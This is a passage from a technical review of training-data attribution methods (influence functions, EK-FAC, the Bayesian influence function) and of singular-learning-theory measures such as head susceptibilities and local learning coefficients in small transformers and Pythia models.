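Under the Laplace approximation, the first-order term of this covariance is the damped influence function with δ = γ/t. Kreer and colleagues carry the expansion further. Let Σ = (tH + γI)⁻¹ be the covariance of the weights, and let H_φ and Hᵢ be the Hessians of the query loss φ and the example loss ℓᵢ. Then

Cov(φ, ℓᵢ) ≈ DφᵀΣDℓᵢ + ½ tr(H_φ Σ Hᵢ Σ) + higher terms,

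where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term multiplies the slopes of the two losses, and the second multiplies their curvatures. Products of a slope and a curvature drop out because a Gaussian is symmetric.

In a single direction with stiffness κ = tμ + γ, the two terms are φ′ℓ′/κ and φ″ℓ″/(2κ²). With κ = 100, slopes of 0.01 and curvatures of 1, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.00005, so the influence function would miss almost the whole effect. This can happen with a squared-error loss when the network fits both examples nearly perfectly, because the curvatures don't shrink as the slopes approach zero. With the usual classification loss, the curvature shrinks along with the slope, so the BIF adds less to the influence function's estimate for a memorized example.

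The expansion still treats the posterior as a Gaussian, whereas the true covariance also reflects the curved and skewed shape of the low-loss region. Capturing that shape is the main theoretical reason to sample. But the extra terms are higher-order in the weights, not in the data, so the BIF misses interactions between documents, as the influence function does.

### Whether degeneracy rules out the Hessian formula

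In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a forum post announcing the BIF, Hoogland called the covariance approach more theoretically sound because it avoids the ill-defined inverse. A commenter replied that the influence formula does not depend on the unique minimum assumed in its textbook derivation. They cited the two theorems of Mlodozeniec and colleagues described earlier, one from differentiating through a long training run and one about shifting samples from a posterior with very large t. The first assumes that each training step is well approximated by a linear map, that training ends in a local minimum, and that the long-run limit is what matters. The commenter agreed that these assumptions are debatable, but found them more reasonable than assuming a unique global minimum.

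The commenter is right that a singular Hessian does not by itself make the formula meaningless. But the first theorem does not settle what happens in the zero-curvature directions, and it concerns the exact Hessian, which nobody can invert for a large network. In practice, we are therefore comparing a sampler that has its own errors with an approximation such as EK-FAC.

### How EK-FAC approximates the inverse

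Cruder ways of inverting the curvature can fail. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tested several on a vision-language model. With the raw Hessian, the iterative solver repeatedly hit negative curvature and stopped early. A Gauss–Newton matrix built from a limited set of examples worked better, but its damped inverse was so close to a multiple of the identity that the scores approached plain gradient similarity, and the team settled on EK-FAC instead.

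EK-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix and ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has 10¹² entries. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs, a, and the gradient with respect to its outputs before the activation function, s. K-FAC, the older version, therefore averages aaᵀ and ssᵀ separately over the data. This gives two matrices of a million entries each, which are easy to invert, and their Kronecker product approximates the full block.

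Averaging separately is correct only if a and s are independent. Suppose a layer has one input and one output. On half the examples a² = 4 and s² = 0, and on the other half a² = 0 and s² = 4. The weight's gradient, a × s, is always zero, so the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 2 × 2 = 4. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient measured along that eigenvector, which is zero here. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, EK-FAC's approximation is provably at least as close to the true block as K-FAC's.

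More data make the averages more precise, but they do not remove these errors:

- The Gauss–Newton matrix omits part of the Hessian. The omitted part disappears if the network fits every training example perfectly, but not in general.
- The curvature between layers is missing.
- The eigenvectors are still K-FAC's, and they can point in the wrong directions.
- Convolutional layers need further assumptions, for instance that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated.
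- EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers, so it leaves out others, such as normalization layers.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each simplification lowers the score. They used small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, where they could compute the full Hessian, and trained about 5,000 networks per setting to check the predictions. More accurate curvature consistently predicted retraining better. In an eight-layer network trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), going from the full Hessian to K-FAC lowered the score in four steps. Dropping the curvature between layers caused 47% of the total drop, K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues 39%, its wrong eigenvectors 9%, and the Gauss–Newton substitution 5%. After only ten epochs, the Gauss–Newton substitution caused 72% of the drop.

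EK-FAC corrects only the eigenvalues, so in the fully trained network it would recover about two-fifths of what K-FAC loses. Even that gain may not carry over to larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the eigenvalue correction did not clearly help in their GPT-2-type models, though they used compressed gradients and judged each method by the sentences it retrieved.

### The linear datamodeling score

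Removing one example at a time and retraining is too noisy and takes too much compute, so most recent comparisons use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers train new networks on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the outcome by summing the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outcomes.

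Suppose a method scores four training examples, A to D, at −4, −1, +1 and +2 for their effect on the loss of one query.

| Training subset | Predicted effect | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −5 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| A and D | −2 | 2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 |
| C and D | +3 | 4 | 1.20 | 4 |

Two of the four ranks are off by one, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The LDS is the average of this correlation over queries. Only the ranking of the predictions affects the score, so a method could be wrong by a constant factor of a thousand and still score 1.

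This is the usual definition, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also uses. The formula printed by Kreer and colleagues instead correlates predictions with outcomes across the queries for each subset, and then averages over subsets. Suppose three test images have losses of about 0.1, 1 and 3 whichever subset the network was trained on. Under this formula, a method that always predicts 1, 2 and 3 for them would get a perfect score, even though it has no information about which training data help. If Kreer and colleagues' code follows the printed formula, part of any agreement between methods may reflect which test images are hard, and the paper's scores are not comparable with those from other studies.

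### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Kreer and colleagues used a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network with about two million weights, and 47,500 training images from CIFAR-10. They computed influence scores for all or part of this training set, then retrained the network on 100 random subsets containing 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the scored images. The queries were the 10,000 test images. They repeated the process, including the retraining, five times with different random seeds.

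They compared the BIF with EK-FAC, gradient similarity and TRAK, which projects the gradients onto a smaller number of random directions and corrects for curvature in that smaller space. They published the scores as curves, without a table of values. Overall, the BIF and EK-FAC scored within the margin of error of each other and consistently beat the other two. EK-FAC did slightly better on larger datasets and the BIF on smaller ones. TRAK normally averages over several trained networks but had only one here, so these scores probably understate how well it performs. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

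The scores varied substantially from seed to seed, but those for the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general fail to capture the effect of individual examples. Because the methods share this variation, overlapping error bars are a weak test of whether the BIF and EK-FAC are tied. The average difference between the two within each seed would show a small advantage much more clearly.

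The advantage on small datasets is hard to interpret because the retrained networks had so little training. The network that supplied the influence scores trained for eight epochs, while the retrained ones trained for a single epoch in batches of 1,024 images. The largest subset, 70% of all the images, gives only about 33 updates. In one of the smaller settings, 10% of the images are scored and the networks retrain on 10% of those, about 475 images, which is less than one batch. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that an example's influence can change sign or peak sharply as a network learns, so scores from a network after eight epochs may not suit one trained for at most one epoch. Kreer and colleagues decline to attribute the advantage to higher-order terms, since errors in the Kronecker factors or some more mundane difference could also explain it.

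### The Pythia-14M comparison

In an appendix, Kreer and colleagues report a similar test on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, and predicted its loss on 256 other passages.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

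The BIF scores half as high as EK-FAC, even with the best sampler settings found in a wide search. Typical settings would do worse. If the standard deviations describe the spread among the 100 subsets, the standard errors are about 0.01. The BIF's deficit would then be far too large to be chance, but the gap between EK-FAC and gradient similarity would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Kreer and colleagues attribute the deficit to the sampler. They say that nobody yet understands how the inverse temperature, the pull towards w* and the step size interact in language models, and they expect better samplers to close the gap. This is plausible, but they have not tested it. Another possible cause is that they sampled only the attention weights in this experiment, although the fine-tuning changed every weight. The BIF therefore could not detect influence through the rest of the network.

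The test also favours gradient similarity. Training on half of the passages in batches of 256 takes only eight updates, at a low learning rate. After so few small steps, the change in the model is close to a sum of gradients taken at nearly the same point, and curvature has little effect on it.

An LDS of 0.2 may be too low to be useful for changing a model's behaviour by filtering its data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Across four open-weight models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with refusals, or with attempts to answer, shifted the behaviour much more than doing the same to random examples. The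 scores identified examples that mattered but poorly predicted the effect of reweighting them, which is the change the formula describes.

### Speed on larger models

Sampling may have a practical advantage in large models even if it is no more accurate. Kreer and colleagues timed both methods on Pythia models of increasing size, scoring 400 training passages against 18 queries. For the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, with the same peak GPU memory. Most of EK-FAC's time went into fitting the curvature matrices on a million passages. For Pythia-2.8B, these matrices took up 41 gibibytes on disk. Kreer and colleagues also had to run EK-FAC in a memory-saving mode that moves some of the work off the GPUs.

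This experiment measured only speed, because retraining these models to test accuracy would have taken too much compute. Kreer and colleagues looked at the passages each method ranked highest for one query to Pythia-2.8B, and neither set made obvious sense.

The advantage also depends on the small number of passages and queries. EK-FAC fits its matrices once and can reuse them for any later query, whereas the BIF has to run the network on every training example at every draw. With the 2,000 draws used here, scoring a million documents would take two billion forward passes. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Kreer and colleagues list 50 million tokens, about three billion weights, and the choice of sampler settings among the method's limits. The BIF could therefore help an auditor check a few suspicious documents but not search a pretraining corpus.

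### What the near-tie shows

On CIFAR-10, the higher-order terms may matter little, or they may help but sampling error cancels the benefit. A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the first explanation alone is not enough.

Wang and colleagues kept the damped influence formula, without adding higher-order terms, but inverted the Gauss–Newton matrix more accurately. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it over a few hundred iterations, which removes the errors caused by treating layers separately and by using Kronecker factors. On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over several networks. The BIF doesn't use Kronecker factors either, so with perfect sampling and the same damping it should get much of this improvement even if every higher-order term were zero. Yet it only tied with EK-FAC. This is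 a strong hint but not proof, because the two studies differ in their retraining and apparently in their LDS formula, and averaging over networks accounts for some of ASTRA's gain.

The sampler's settings may explain the missing benefit. Kreer and colleagues ran four chains of 100 draws, with t = 200, γ = 10,000 and ε = 0.00001. With these settings, a chain moving in a direction without curvature needs about 2/(εγ) = 20 steps to lose most of its correlation with its earlier position, so the 400 draws are equivalent to roughly 20 independent ones. A correlation estimated from 20 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.2, large enough to hide most individual influences.

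The pull towards w* was also strong. By the rule δ = γ/t, it corresponds to damping of 50, compared with 0.00000001 for EK-FAC. To leading order, the BIF therefore weighted all directions with curvature well below 50 almost equally. Wang and colleagues found on two image datasets that discarding the low-curvature directions made influence scores much worse at predicting the results of retraining. The BIF still beat gradient similarity on CIFAR-10, so it captured useful information beyond the gradients, either from the highest-curvature directions or from higher-order terms.

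Kreer and colleagues varied t and γ over a range corresponding to damping from 0.33 to 1,000. The LDS stayed stable as long as they discarded the first 100 steps and the loss settled. But most of a trained network's eigenvalues are typically near zero, so even damping of 0.33 may hide the directions that matter.

A better test would use a network small enough that its damped Hessian can be inverted exactly, such as the digit classifiers of Hong and colleagues, and set δ = γ/t for every method. It would also run the sampler with the training loss replaced by its quadratic expansion and the recorded losses by their linear expansions. In that case the exact covariance equals the damped influence function up to a factor of t, so any discrepancy must come from the sampler.

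| Comparison | What a gap would reveal |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC and the exact damped inverse | The cost of EK-FAC's simplifications |
| The exact damped inverse and the sampler on the simplified problem | Sampling error |
| The sampler on the simplified problem and on the real network | Higher-order terms, once the sampling error is small |

Scoring all four estimates against the same retrained networks would then show whether the higher-order terms improve the predictions or only change them. An exact inverse is infeasible for the ResNet-9, but ASTRA could replace it. A useful first step would be to run the BIF on the ResNet-9 with ten times as many draws and a much weaker pull, since a clear rise in its score would mean the original sampling had lowered it.

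None of the later studies discussed here includes such a test. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses the local BIF to detect anomalous behaviour, which does not check its predictions of retraining, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not include the BIF in their retraining study. The evidence that it can match EK-FAC on retraining therefore still comes from its developers and covers one small image network.

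## Susceptibilities of language model components

A safety researcher may want to know which documents influenced an output, and also which part of a network a kind of data has shaped. That part might be an attention head, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The covariance method extends to this second question because φ can be any function of the weights, including one that describes a single head. For the function that researchers have chosen, the influence formula gives exactly zero, however accurately the Hessian is approximated.

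### What the susceptibility of a head measures

Call the head's weights v and all the other weights u. Hold u at its trained values, sample only v, and record the excess loss K = L − L(w*) at each draw. The average of K over the draws, multiplied by t, is the LLC estimate for that head alone. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied how this average responds when the training data shift towards, for example, legal text or computer code. They estimate

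χ = −⟨K ΔL⟩_C + ⟨K⟩_C ⟨ΔL⟩_full,

where the subscript C marks averages in which only the head's weights vary, and "full" marks averages in which every weight varies. The same formula can be written as

χ = −Cov_C(K, ΔL) + ⟨K⟩_C (⟨ΔL⟩_full − ⟨ΔL⟩_C).

The covariance term is the response of the head's average excess loss, divided by t. The remaining term arises because the formal definition includes only weight settings with u at its trained values, and shifting the data changes how probable those settings are under the full posterior.

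To study a single token in its context, Baker and colleagues set ΔL to the loss on that token minus the average loss. The susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average of the susceptibilities to its tokens. When changes to a head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on a token, the covariance term makes χ negative, and they infer that the head was probably helping to predict that token. They take a positive χ to suggest that the head suppresses the token.

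### Why the influence function is zero

Like the training loss, K has zero slope at w*, so its influence function is zero, whether it is computed with an exact inverse, a damped inverse or EK-FAC. A small change in the data moves the minimum a small distance s, and the excess loss changes only in proportion to s².

Real training stops short of a minimum, so a computed influence would not be exactly zero. But it would reflect the slope left over from unfinished training, which is weak evidence about the head's role.

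Elliott and Murfet give a full formula for the next term, assuming that H is invertible and that φ has zero slope at w*. Write S for H⁻¹, T for the third derivatives of L, A and Φ for the second and third derivatives of φ, and b and B for the first and second derivatives of the other quantity, ψ. Then

Cov(φ, ψ) ≈ (1/2t²) [ tr(ASBS) + (Sb)ᵀ(Φ:S) − bᵀSAS(T:S) − (Sb)ᵀ(T:SAS) ],

where T:M is the vector with entries Σⱼₖ TᵢⱼₖMⱼₖ. The trace multiplies the curvatures of φ and ψ. The terms containing T appear because a loss with third derivatives makes the posterior lopsided, and the Laplace approximation misses this.

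A model with one weight shows the effect. Let L = ½μx² + (a/6)x³ + (c/24)x⁴, so that a is the third derivative at the minimum, and take φ = x² and ψ = x. Only the terms with T survive, and they give

Cov(x², x) ≈ −2a/(μ³t²).

When a is positive, the loss rises more slowly for negative x, so the weight moves further from zero on that side. Large values of x² therefore tend to occur with negative values of x. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it gives zero covariance between x and x². The table compares the formula with direct numerical integration for a = 1, c = 4 and t = 100.

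| Curvature μ | Formula | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.00020 | −0.00019 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.043 |

Making the curvature ten times smaller makes the formula's answer a thousand times larger, and almost five times too large. At μ = 0.1, the formula would be accurate to about 2% if t were 100,000. The expansion explains what the covariance detects, but it cannot replace sampling in a network with many nearly flat directions.

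When φ is K itself and ψ is the loss ℓ on one token minus the average loss, the general formula simplifies to

Cov(K, ℓ − L) ≈ (1/2t²) [ Σᵢ (∂ᵢ²ℓ − μᵢ)/μᵢ − Σᵢ (∂ᵢℓ/μᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼⱼ/μⱼ ].

Differences in curvature between tokens could produce structure even if the third derivatives are zero, so Elliott and Murfet are too quick to treat the structure Baker and colleagues found as direct evidence of nonzero third derivatives. The sum without T compares the curvature of the token's loss with the average curvature, and it cancels when averaged over the training data but not for individual tokens. For example, if L is exactly quadratic in one weight and a token's loss has twice the average curvature, the covariance is 1/(2t²).

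### Heads in a three-million-weight transformer

Baker and colleagues studied a language model with three million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no other kind of layer between them. The model uses a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and was trained on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They probed it with 13 parts of the Pile, including GitHub code, legal opinions, patents, mathematics problems and Enron emails. For each part, they computed the response to a mixture in which 10% of the data came from that part.

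The experiments ran SGLD with t = 30, γ = 300 and ε = 0.001, using four chains for each head, with 200 draws per chain for whole datasets and 100 for individual tokens. The pull of strength γ corresponds to damping of δ = γ/t = 10, which affects what the experiment can detect. With the pull included, the trace term for K becomes ½ Σᵢ μᵢBᵢᵢ/(tμᵢ + γ)². For equal Bᵢᵢ, a direction with curvature 10 counts most, and one with curvature 0.01 counts 250 times less. The flattest directions therefore contribute almost nothing to this term, although the theory without a pull gives them the most weight.

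The team then collected susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each dataset, standardized them for each head, and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each layer. PCA finds the patterns across heads that account for the most variation between tokens.

| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Interpretation by Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries, with all heads alike |
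| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction heads and their partners against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching, less clearly |

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a rare name occurs twice, for example, the head finds the first occurrence and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on heads in the earlier layer that keep track of the previous token. Earlier work by an overlapping team had identified five heads in this circuit. The second component gave all five the same sign and the other three heads the opposite sign. The signs matched the circuit in this way in four models trained from different random seeds. A random split of eight heads into two groups would match a given split only about once in 127 tries, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance.

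The first component may dominate because the quantity ⟨ΔL⟩_full is the same for every head. It contributes the same pattern across tokens to each head, up to a scale factor that standardizing removes. The tokens that score high on this component include word endings and repeated sequences. A trained model usually predicts these well, and their loss plausibly rises more than average when noise disturbs all the weights. Much of the component could therefore measure how sensitive each prediction is to noise in the weights, and carry little information about any particular head.

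*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), a later paper on the same model, reports that the raw susceptibilities to repeated sequences were positive for every head, including the induction heads that predict them. The heads differed in the size of the response. A positive raw value is therefore not enough to show that a head suppresses a token.

### Checks against ablation and other measures

Ablation, which here means setting a head's output to zero, is a direct way to test what the head does. Using GitHub code and mathematics problems, Baker and colleagues compared the per-token susceptibilities of two heads with the change in each token's loss after ablation. The correlations were negligible. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not, but it also means that ablation does not confirm the individual susceptibility values. Ablation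 supports them indirectly, because the earlier work had used it to help establish the roles of some heads, and the PCA grouped the heads in a similar way.

Two further comparisons do not close this gap. A head's average susceptibility on a token was almost unrelated to how strongly its output weights directly favour that token. PCA of whole-dataset susceptibilities over the course of training again separated the induction heads from most other heads in their layer. But because it used the same kind of measurement, it tests only whether the result is stable, not whether it is correct.

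Baker and colleagues also plotted average per-token susceptibilities against susceptibilities to whole datasets. The correlation was 0.958 and the slope was 9.794, close to the value of 10 expected for a 10% mixture. Both quantities are covariances at the original posterior, so the slope shows that the two calculations are consistent but doesn't test the linear prediction. To test it, one would sample again with the mixed data and measure how much each head's average excess loss changed.

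Estimating susceptibilities for larger models is feasible, though each head needs its own chains. Baker and colleagues report that covering all the heads at a single point in training costs about $2,000 for a model with 410 million weights and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

### Choosing data to strengthen or weaken a circuit

Wang and Murfet's method, which they call patterning, runs the calculation in reverse to find a reweighting of the data that would produce a desired change in the heads' averages. The susceptibilities form a matrix X, with a row for each head and a column for each token. To first order, a small change Δq in the weighting of the data changes the heads' averages by tXΔq. Solving this equation for Δq with the pseudo-inverse of X gives the smallest suitable reweighting.

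The singular value decomposition of X pairs each pattern across heads with a pattern across tokens and gives the pair a strength σ. Shifting the data along the token pattern changes the heads along the paired head pattern in proportion to σ. In layer 1 of Baker and colleagues' standardized data, the shares of variance imply that σ for the second component is one-sixteenth of σ for the first. Changing the heads by a given amount along the second component therefore takes a reweighting sixteen times as large, which may no longer be small.

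Wang and Murfet used the second component to target the induction circuit. They reweighted the training loss on tokens with strongly negative scores on that component, mainly repeated sequences, and trained four models at each weighting.

| Weight on these tokens | Predicted effect on the circuit | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weaker or absent | Almost no induction heads; susceptibilities to repeated sequences about a tenth of normal |
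| 1 | None | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Stronger | Earlier formation; final susceptibilities slightly above normal |
| 4 | Stronger still | Earlier formation, often with three induction heads; final susceptibilities slightly above normal |

Every change went in the predicted direction. However, anyone who knows what an induction head does would probably have made the same predictions, since a model is unlikely to learn to continue repeated sequences if training doesn't reward it for doing so. Removing the tokens also had the side effect of changing the susceptibilities to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

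If the response were linear, the susceptibilities would have stayed constant as the weighting changed. Their tenfold drop at a weight of 0 suggests that removing the tokens went outside the linear range. The small increases at weights of 2 and 4 could mean either that the response was nearly linear or that the circuit had reached its full strength. Wang and Murfet predicted only directions, so their experiment does not show at what weight the linear estimate stops being accurate.

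In their other experiment, they tried to control which of two rules a transformer learns. The model has to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A model can then classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by only counting brackets. Its accuracy on the missing sequences shows which rule it learned.

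According to singular learning theory, when two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training sequences that would raise the LLC of one solution but not the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, examined the sequences for which the two rules differed most, and generated more sequences of the same two kinds. "Almost nested" sequences are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra opening brackets or two extra closing brackets, and the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets for more of their length. They trained 100 new models for each kind.

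| Sequences added | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the missing sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Up for nesting | Up for nesting, almost none for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Up for counting | Down for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

Adding almost nested sequences worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding almost equal sequences made nesting more common, as Wang and Murfet wanted, but the LLC for counting fell, although they had predicted from the susceptibilities that it would rise. The increase in nesting still fits the theory that the posterior favors a lower LLC, because the LLC for nesting fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction may have failed because their change to the data was too large for a linear response.

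The experiment also relied on human judgement at a crucial step, since the team described the extreme examples and generated similar ones instead of applying the calculated weights. It also assumed that ordinary training finds the solutions the posterior favours, an assumption Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis with some support.

### Sampling does not extend the linear range

Sampling removes the need for an invertible Hessian, but a susceptibility is still a first derivative, and for observables like the excess loss the linear approximation holds over an especially narrow range. Suppose we add hx to the loss of the earlier one-weight model, with μ = 1, a = 1, c = 4 and t = 100. For h = 0.1, the linear estimate from the exact covariance is a rise of 0.002 in the average of x². Integrating over the new posterior gives a rise of about 0.012, more than six times as much. The minimum moves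 by roughly h/μ, which adds about (h/μ)² to the average, and the susceptibility misses this term because its first derivative is zero at h = 0.

The linear part of the response is about 2ah/(μ³t). It exceeds the squared part only when h is below 2a/(μt), or 0.02 in this example. A larger t concentrates the posterior and narrows this range. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a and the susceptibility to any such tilt are both zero, but the average still changes. A susceptibility near zero therefore does not show that a head would be unaffected by a substantial change in the training data.

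### What the consistency theorem covers

The theory defines susceptibilities using the true data distribution, but an analyst has only a finite sample. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the sample estimate approaches the true value in singular models, provided that the number of data points n and the inverse temperature t both grow without limit and t/n goes to zero. The usual choice t = n/log n meets this condition. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about the tails of the data, the average error also goes to zero.

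Like Watanabe's formula, the theorem requires a bounded region of weights and an analytic log-likelihood. The second condition excludes ReLU networks but not the attention-only model of Baker and colleagues. The proof also assumes independent data points, but successive tokens in a text depend on one another.

For the excess loss of a head, the theorem gives a weak guarantee, because the difference between the estimate and the true value goes to zero but so does the true value. In the one-weight example, the covariance is about −0.0002 at t = 100 and −0.00000002 at t = 10,000. An estimator that always returned twice the true value would also satisfy the theorem. The proof shows that the averages entering the covariance agree in their leading terms, which suggests that the real estimator does better. But the covariance is a difference between such terms, and the theorem doesn't bound the estimate's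 relative error at any particular n and t.

Patterning needs an additional safeguard because a small error in X can turn a singular value of zero into a tiny positive one, which the pseudo-inverse then divides by. The estimated reweighting can therefore be badly wrong even when every entry of X is nearly right. Elliott and Murfet show that ridge regularization, which replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r) for a fixed positive r, restores consistency, but the estimate then converges to a regularized version of the answer.

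The theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior and explicitly excludes the bias of SGLD. That bias can be large at the settings Baker and colleagues used. Even with exact gradients, the finite step size inflates the chain's variance by a factor of 1.08 in a direction without curvature and 5.7 at a curvature of 100, and the chain diverges at curvatures above about 123. Minibatch noise adds to the error. Separately, the draws may not stay in the low-loss region around the trained weights.

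## Curvature and sampling in Pythia-1B

Safety researchers want to know when and where in a network a capability forms. One proposal is to track the local learning coefficient (LLC) during training. In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used the LLC to divide a transformer's training into discrete stages, which they matched to changes in its behaviour and internal structure. The LLC is usually estimated with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so estimates can't be checked against it. If the SGLD samples move far from the trained weights, the estimates reflect a different part of weight space.

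*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. A simple quadratic estimate was almost exact close to the trained weights, but the SGLD chains did not stay there.

### A circuit found without geometry

The test task was closing brackets. After "( [ ] (", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")", which matches the most recent unmatched bracket. A short algorithm solves this by keeping a stack of open brackets, so quantities such as the current depth have a known value at every position. Pythia-1B learned the task gradually and only in part. At the end of training, it predicted the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time, and 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four types of closing bracket,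 it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each token position separately), for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues identified the bracket circuit by intervening on components at the final checkpoint, for instance by setting an output to zero or replacing it along a single path. They assigned 26 components to five stages, from encoding the current token to shaping the final prediction. As a check, they took the outputs of the early components and removed the 24 directions that carry information about the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. They did not use curvature or the LLC for any of this, so the circuit can serve as an independent reference.

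They then measured the geometry of each component at all 154 released checkpoints. They used the divergence between the predictions of the trained model and those of a perturbed copy as the loss. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this loss, which is not true of the training loss. They expressed each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, so a radius of r = 0.025 means random noise 2.5% the size of a typical weight.

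They also set limits in advance on how much a perturbed model can differ and still count as the same model. The divergence may not exceed 0.02 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), the loss may change by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy by at most two percentage points, and no matrix may move by more than half its typical weight. Each draw must meet these limits at its full displacement and at half and a quarter of it.

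### The LLC estimate as a sum over eigenvalues

For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate reduces, as before, to a sum over eigenvalues, which needs no sampling. With γ = 1/r² the sum is

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ tr²μᵢ / (1 + tr²μᵢ),

where μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher matrix. Take three eigenvalues and r = 0.1.

| Fisher eigenvalue | Contribution at t = 1 | Contribution at t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
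| 10 | 0.0455 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.250 |
| Total | 0.046 | 1.245 |

The estimate measures rather different things at different temperatures. At t = 1 it is close to ½tr² times the sum of the eigenvalues (the Fisher trace), and the largest eigenvalue accounts for 99% of it. At t = 100,000 it is more like a count of well-constrained directions, each adding one half. Doubling the largest eigenvalue would raise the estimate by 82% at t = 1 and leave it almost unchanged at t = 100,000.

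One attention head has 2.1 million weights and one MLP has 33.6 million, so their Fisher matrices are too large to store. Ji and colleagues used the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by a few random vectors to estimate how many eigenvalues there are of each size. They did this for all 22,176 pairs of component and checkpoint.

In theory, the count should level off at the LLC as t grows. In Pythia-1B it never levelled off. It roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in tr² between 10,000 and 1,000,000, because the eigenvalues decrease towards zero without a gap. The number of directions the data constrain therefore has no single value here, and estimates of it are comparable only at the same tr².

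### The quartic correction

The quadratic formula leaves out the higher-order terms of the loss. Add Gaussian noise of size r to a component's weights and average the loss over many draws. Positive and negative displacements are equally likely, so the odd-order terms cancel and the average is

r²A + r⁴B + smaller terms.

Here A is half the Fisher trace and B contains the fourth-order terms. For a single weight with loss ½u² + cu⁴, A is ½ and B is 3c, so two losses with the same curvature can differ in B by any amount. To measure B, Ji and colleagues subtracted four times the average loss at radius r/2 from the average loss at r. This cancels the quadratic parts exactly and leaves ¾r⁴B. At small r and fixed t, the quartic terms change the LLC estimate by about tr⁴B.

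They compared the average loss with its quadratic approximation for 33 components at every checkpoint.

| Radius r | Pairs with every draw inside the region | Median gap between average loss and quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

The 0.04% figure could miss large departures from the quadratic approximation in flat directions, because steep directions dominate the average loss in a random direction. A second test addresses much of this problem by drawing samples from the Gaussian posterior at a high temperature setting. These samples vary little in the steep directions and much more in the flat ones, where the approximation is most suspect. At tr² = 10,000 and r = 0.0125, the median quartic correction was still only 0.032% of the estimate, and the correction was below 0.33% in 90% of cases.

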